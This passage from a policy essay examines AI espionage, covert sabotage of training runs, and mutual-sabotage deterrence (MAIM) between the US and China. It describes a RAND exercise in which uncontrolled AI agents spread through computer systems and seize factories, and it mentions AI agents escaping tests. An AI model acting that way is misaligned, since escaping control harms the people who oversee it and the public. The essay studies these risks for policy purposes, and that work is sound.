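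Mahmood presents the passport measure as a way of hoarding talent to slow down American companies. It could equally be an attempt to protect DeepSeek from foreign recruiters and spies. China has reason to worry, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described the NSA breaking into the network of the Chinese technology company Huawei. American officials replied that they don't steal trade secrets to help American companies.

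Travel limits probably prevent some approaches abroad, but they isolate researchers from foreign colleagues and may make the best ones want to leave. China's vague espionage law also frightens foreign businesses. In July 2025, a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas to three and a half years for spying, but published little about what he had done.

| | Most relevant powers | Duty to secure frontier models | Main weakness |
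|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Prosecution, sanctions and export restrictions | No general federal duty | Protection depends on voluntary cooperation |
| Britain | National Security Act and investment screening | No general duty | Prosecutions can depend on government testimony |
| European Union | AI Act and cyber sanctions | Yes, with fines | Intelligence is national and sanctions need unanimity |
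| China | Counter-Espionage Law and travel limits | Broad network and data security laws | Vague offences and isolated researchers |

### What international law allows

International law doesn't clearly prohibit peacetime espionage, and most countries spy abroad even though their own laws make spying against them a crime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by a group of legal experts, concludes that cyber espionage doesn't in itself break international law, although the way a state carries it out might. A foreign agency that copies a model's weights may therefore do enormous damage without clearly breaking international law.

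The victim state can still respond with acts that are unfriendly but lawful. Expelling diplomats and refusing visas usually qualify, and so do most trade restrictions unless a treaty forbids them. The state can take these steps without proving that the other state broke the law.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal but are lawful as a response to another state's illegal act. Disabling a foreign government's servers might be one. Under the UN commission's articles on state responsibility, the original act must break an international obligation and be attributable to the state, so the acts of a company pursuing its own profit don't qualify. The response must be in proportion to the injury and must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. Before responding, the victim should normally demand that the other state stop, although the victim may take urgent steps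 to protect itself. Countermeasures can't include force and should be reversible as far as possible.

The commission's commentary adds that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If it blames the wrong country, its response is illegal, even if the mistake was honest. This is a legal reason, in addition to the practical ones, to give heavy weight to the harm of a mistaken response.

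Governments disagree about when cyber sabotage is illegal under international law. France says a cyber operation can violate its sovereignty if it has effects on French territory. Britain has argued since 2018 that there is no separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace, and looks instead at whether an operation uses coercion to interfere in a country's affairs. If a foreign state deleted a developer's checkpoints, France would therefore have a simpler legal route to countermeasures than Britain.

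Armed self-defence requires an armed attack. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A missile strike that killed people at a data centre would probably qualify. Stealing a model's weights wouldn't, and on most views, quietly making a model worse wouldn't either. Subversion that caused aircraft to crash might qualify, because lawyers tend to judge cyberattacks by their scale and effects.

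A state that uses force may also have to prove who attacked it. In 1987 and 1988, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, and the United States later justified this as self-defence. It blamed Iran for a missile that had hit a tanker sailing under the American flag. In 2003, about 15 years after the attacks, the International Court of Justice accepted that some evidence pointed to Iran but found it insufficient.

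### How closely should the state protect developers?

Feith wants American counterintelligence agencies to help private companies whose work becomes strategically important, by offering them classified threat intelligence, security assessments and someone to call about a suspicious approach. Frontier developers would also get help with vetting and investigations, and would have to meet serious standards for access, monitoring and incident response. For start-ups, the help would be voluntary at first, and only those that receive classified information or sensitive contracts would have stronger obligations.

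Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, goes further and suggests that Congress direct the Pentagon to impose minimum security standards on every American AI developer, including those with no military contracts. He argues that companies spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft falls on the rest of the country. That is a good argument for some compulsory rules.

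Mahmood's description of the threat is less reliable. He writes that Linwei Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, which the public evidence doesn't establish. He also proposes that American intelligence agencies produce a formal estimate of how far the Chinese state supports AI theft and how much Chinese developers gain from it. That could help with this problem, and an honest estimate could show less state direction than he expects.

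The civil-liberties objection is strongest against broad vetting. Mahmood treats unvetted foreign nationals as a tremendous threat, and officials who shared that view could easily turn a security programme into a search for disloyal immigrants. Staff might also stop reporting problems if the government held a file on each of them, though Mahmood's proposed protection for employees who report security weaknesses would partly offset this. Feith calls for safeguards for civil liberties and openness but says little about what they would be.

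Openness also has practical value because outside researchers find flaws in published models and methods. The more a government treats AI research as a state secret, the less the public can learn about the risks that AI companies themselves pose.

Another risk is state control, because a government that vets a company's staff, tests its models and supplies its threat intelligence has many ways to put pressure on it. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Whatever the merits of that dispute, no foreign state had compromised the company. Developers could reasonably worry about giving the same government more influence over whom they employ. Clear legal limits on how agencies use the information they collect would help, as would a right to challenge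 vetting decisions before an independent judge.

The FBI may also lack the staff. In January 2022, its director, Christopher Wray, said it had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. In October 2025, Senator Mark Warner released bureau figures showing that nearly a quarter of its agents were assigned to immigration enforcement. Feith proposes building the missing capacity, which would take years because an agency can't quickly train people who understand both espionage and machine learning.

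The workload depends on how many people the government tries to vet. If each check takes 40 hours and an investigator works 2,000 hours a year, vetting 5,000 employees at one developer would occupy 100 investigators for a year. Vetting only the 200 who can access the model weights or change the training code would occupy four. The narrower programme would also intrude on far fewer people and focus on those who could do the most damage.

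## Could sabotage, or a false suspicion of it, start a conflict?

Governments mostly treat sabotage as something to prevent or punish, but some strategists think the threat of it could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the best-known version of this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

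### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, before it succeeded. A state that had superintelligence alone might develop weapons its rivals couldn't resist, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to try. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

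The threatened attacks escalate from covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on these stages in advance, build data centres away from cities and eventually accept inspections.

MAIM can keep the peace only if four conditions hold. Each side must be able to see how far the other has got, and sabotage must be able to stop a project or delay it for a long time. Both sides must understand what would provoke an attack and how far the attack would go. The victim must also limit its retaliation.

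### Can rivals see each other's progress?

Frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Developers' security is also weak enough that a capable intelligence service could probably learn a good deal about their work.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and buildings isn't enough to track a rival's progress, because better algorithms can produce a sudden advance without more of either. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials and many leading developers in January 2025. Arnold also imagines the opposite mistake, in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing for superintelligence. Monitoring can also raise tensions, since a spy watching a rival's progress could be stealing its methods.

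*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive stage, in which AI systems do AI research without people, to last months or years, which would give rivals time to notice. Arnold worries about a breakthrough that takes days. Nobody has observed this stage, so the disagreement is hard to settle. But even if poor visibility is dangerous under any policy, it matters more under one that calls for states to attack based on what they see.

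### Would sabotage delay a project for long?

According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sabotage may not delay an AI developer for long. A developer whose run is corrupted can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Physical damage may also be partial: Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a developer's chips, a 90-day run would take about 101 days (90 ÷ 0.89).

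If each attack set the developer's training back 51 days, as in the earlier example, three would set it back about five months. But a developer that had already lost 51 days would presumably look harder for the next attack. MIRI's essay reports that in tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued at a slower pace.

Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on physical vulnerability. The largest data centres are difficult to put underground, and powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. This argument is stronger than the one about corrupted runs, because a checkpoint is useless without chips to run it on, but it depends on much more conspicuous attacks. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds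 of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from continuing its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined state to spend heavily on protection, and that the state's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

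### Would each side know the limits?

The clearest red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that developers will approach it gradually. Engineers such as Boris Cherny already leave their coding to AI, and such help has no obvious point at which it becomes full automation. A foreign government would also have to judge this from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. A nationwide blackout would also be obvious at once, unlike the automation of a company's research.

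### Would retaliation stay limited?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China might therefore decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and not carry out its threat of sabotage.

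Past cyber sabotage gives some reason for optimism. After Stuxnet became public, the United States blamed Iran for attacks that disrupted American banks' websites, and Iran denied responsibility. Neither side went to war over either operation. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a few hundred centrifuges were not expected to decide which country dominated the world.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading in one respect. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on each side being able to hit back after a first strike, so striking first gained nothing. Under MAIM, a state gains by attacking before its rival succeeds. Each side may then attack early because it expects the other to, and Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear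 programme, but China could retaliate far more heavily than Iran.

### What later work adds

Hendrycks and colleagues last revised their paper in April 2025, and the reply to critics followed that September. Much of the newer work comes from RAND. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do so. The invented scores below show how this works, with the American score first.

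| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States gains a point by sabotaging, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and score 2, although each would score 3 if neither did. In Root's models, repeating the game made the rivalry worse, even though repetition can help in games like this because each side can punish a betrayal in the next round. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes also made the rivalry worse. Cooperation became more plausible when he added dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. These results depend on assumed payoffs, so they show how mutual sabotage could become the norm but not how likely it is.

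In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that someone can find each step likely and still doubt that MAIM will work.

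### Sabotage that the victim never recognises

The risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it doesn't know who is responsible, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". But the state does have to know that sabotage is happening, and the covert attacks at the bottom of the escalation ladder are designed to look like accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that unpredictable training failures give such attacks cover.

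Sabotage deters a government from starting a project only if the government recognizes the risk. Suppose it values a successful project at 100, the attempt costs 20, and a rival has a 90% chance of stopping it through sabotage. If the government knows this, the project is worth −10 on average (0.1 × 100 − 20), and it should give up. If it has blamed every past failure on bugs and thinks the chance of being stopped by sabotage is only 10%, the project appears to be worth 70 (0.9 × 100 − 20), and it goes ahead even though the real chance is still 90%.

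Stuxnet had this weakness. While Iranian engineers blamed faulty centrifuges, they replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

An attacker could privately claim responsibility, but that would give up the deniability that made covert sabotage attractive. The victim might also not believe the claim, since a state could take credit for bugs in a rival's systems that it didn't cause. A bluff might still work in some cases. Delaney suggests that if China merely claimed to have planted a backdoor in a model, the United States might not trust that model with military work.

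### Two ways to misread a failure

Suppose an American developer's most important training run collapses while Chinese and American warships are facing each other near Taiwan. Engineers can't reproduce the fault, and one server has contacted an address that Chinese hackers once used. American officials decide that China is responsible and disable computers at a Chinese data centre, but the real cause was a batch of defective chips. Chinese officials know they did nothing, so they assume the accusation is a pretext and retaliate, which the Americans take as proof that they were right.

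A false suspicion of sabotage may have helped start the Spanish-American War in 1898. The American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 people, and a naval inquiry blamed a mine. Many Americans held Spain responsible, and the two countries were at war within weeks of the inquiry's report. In 1976, an investigation led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps with a coal fire. Historians still disagree about what caused it. The United States and Spain were also already in conflict over Cuba before the explosion.

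In a cyber case that ended better, intruders broke into American military computers in February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Baghdad. Investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. The investigators had a few weeks to do this, but they might not get that long if officials believed a rival was days from superintelligence.

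Suppose China does sabotage an American training run, as a limited warning. The developer blames a firmware update and restarts from a checkpoint with the malware still in place. Beijing sees the work continuing, concludes that Washington has ignored the warning, and cuts the power to the data centre. Washington never noticed the first attack, so it sees this one as an unprovoked escalation. When investigators then find the older malware, they may interpret it as months of preparation for war.

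A government that demands stronger evidence before calling a failure sabotage will blame rivals for fewer accidents, but it will also miss more attacks. Even a low error rate makes a false accusation likely over time. Suppose officials examine 50 suspicious failures a year, all of them accidental, and have a 1% chance of wrongly calling each one an attack. The chance of at least one false accusation is about 39% in a year and 92% in five years. A stable arrangement therefore has to be able to survive a false alarm.

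### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND tested how American officials might respond to an attack of uncertain origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which a total of 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The groups ranged from one made up entirely of current and former officials to one with a single official among 12 people.

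In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody tells the players who did it. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

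The players first asked whether China was involved. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. Mobilising against China would make it hard to get its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could have ruined the best response.

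Fear of a second attack pushed the players towards more aggressive options. They also found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The exercise is good evidence that uncertainty about the attacker can paralyse or divide well-informed people, but much weaker evidence of what a real government would do. Nobody played the Chinese leadership, so no thinking opponent could respond to the players' choices. The designers had deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI, and they adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues use the results to identify questions and missing capabilities, and don't report how often players chose each option. The scenario also involved an attack on infrastructure, which is deadlier and more visible than a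 spoiled training run.

Another series of games does include rival governments. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the front-runner from deploying transformative AI. Players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so they may do it more readily than real leaders would.

### Hotlines and incident notification

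In all four runs of RAND's exercise, players wanted a channel to Beijing that was in place before the crisis. In September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would create a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an earlier proposal, from talks in New York, for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

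The published commitments, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are short and don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work could matter as much as the AI commitments if a dispute over a data centre spread to the Taiwan Strait.

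The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, shows how such a channel can help. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during a war in which Moscow supported the Arab side. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate, so they did not have to guess why the aircraft were there.

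A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call. Even a message that gets through may not change the other side's behaviour. In October 2016, the Obama administration used a link set up for cyber incidents to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia denied interfering, and publication of the stolen emails continued. In one run of RAND's exercise, players worried that a rogue AI might have compromised the telephone network, so an AI hotline should have a backup that doesn't depend on ordinary networks.

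Governments can also agree to notify each other of dangerous incidents without waiting to be asked. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about unexplained nuclear incidents, and about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI could require each government to ask the other about a suspicious failure before retaliating, and to warn the other when an AI agent had escaped from a test.

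Such warnings also have to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews. With AI, a government would face a further problem because private companies hold most of the information. The government can't report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in until the company responsible has worked out what happened and informed officials.

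### Joint investigations and promises not to attack

The United States and China have no public agreement to investigate AI incidents together. Air accident investigations offer a precedent. When a China Eastern Boeing crashed in March 2022, American investigators assisted the Chinese inquiry, and a laboratory in Washington helped read the flight recorders. But China controlled publication, and three years later it had still not released a final report.

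AI sabotage would be harder to investigate jointly, because the logs, code and weights that investigators need are also what a spy would want. A more realistic arrangement might let each side submit specific questions or malware samples without giving the other access to its systems. A suspected state could also volunteer records that clear it. These would be most convincing if they explained details that only the victim knew, as OpenAI's test transcripts did for Hugging Face.

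Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, but accepts that mistrust would limit the value of these promises. India and Pakistan made a related agreement in 1988 that bans attacks on each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes. A list of data centres would be less reassuring if either side thought the other might break its promise, because it would also be a list of targets.

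Promises about cyberattacks have a weaker record, partly because states can break them secretly. In 2015, the United Nations group of experts that discussed accusations between states also agreed that no state should deliberately damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied involvement. This was a hard test of the pledge, because it was voluntary and Russia and Ukraine were already fighting in eastern Ukraine. A promise not to bomb data centres would be easier to monitor than a promise not to corrupt training runs.

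Some protection doesn't require a rival's agreement. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* for making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, much as protected nuclear forces helped to stabilise the Cold War. Secure backups and spare computing capacity would let a developer resume work while investigators were still looking for the cause, so its government would have less reason to retaliate quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a rival may see a heavily protected project as a bid for dominance. That objection applies more to a secret underground data centre than to an uncorrupted saved copy of a model, which is equally useful when a chip fails.
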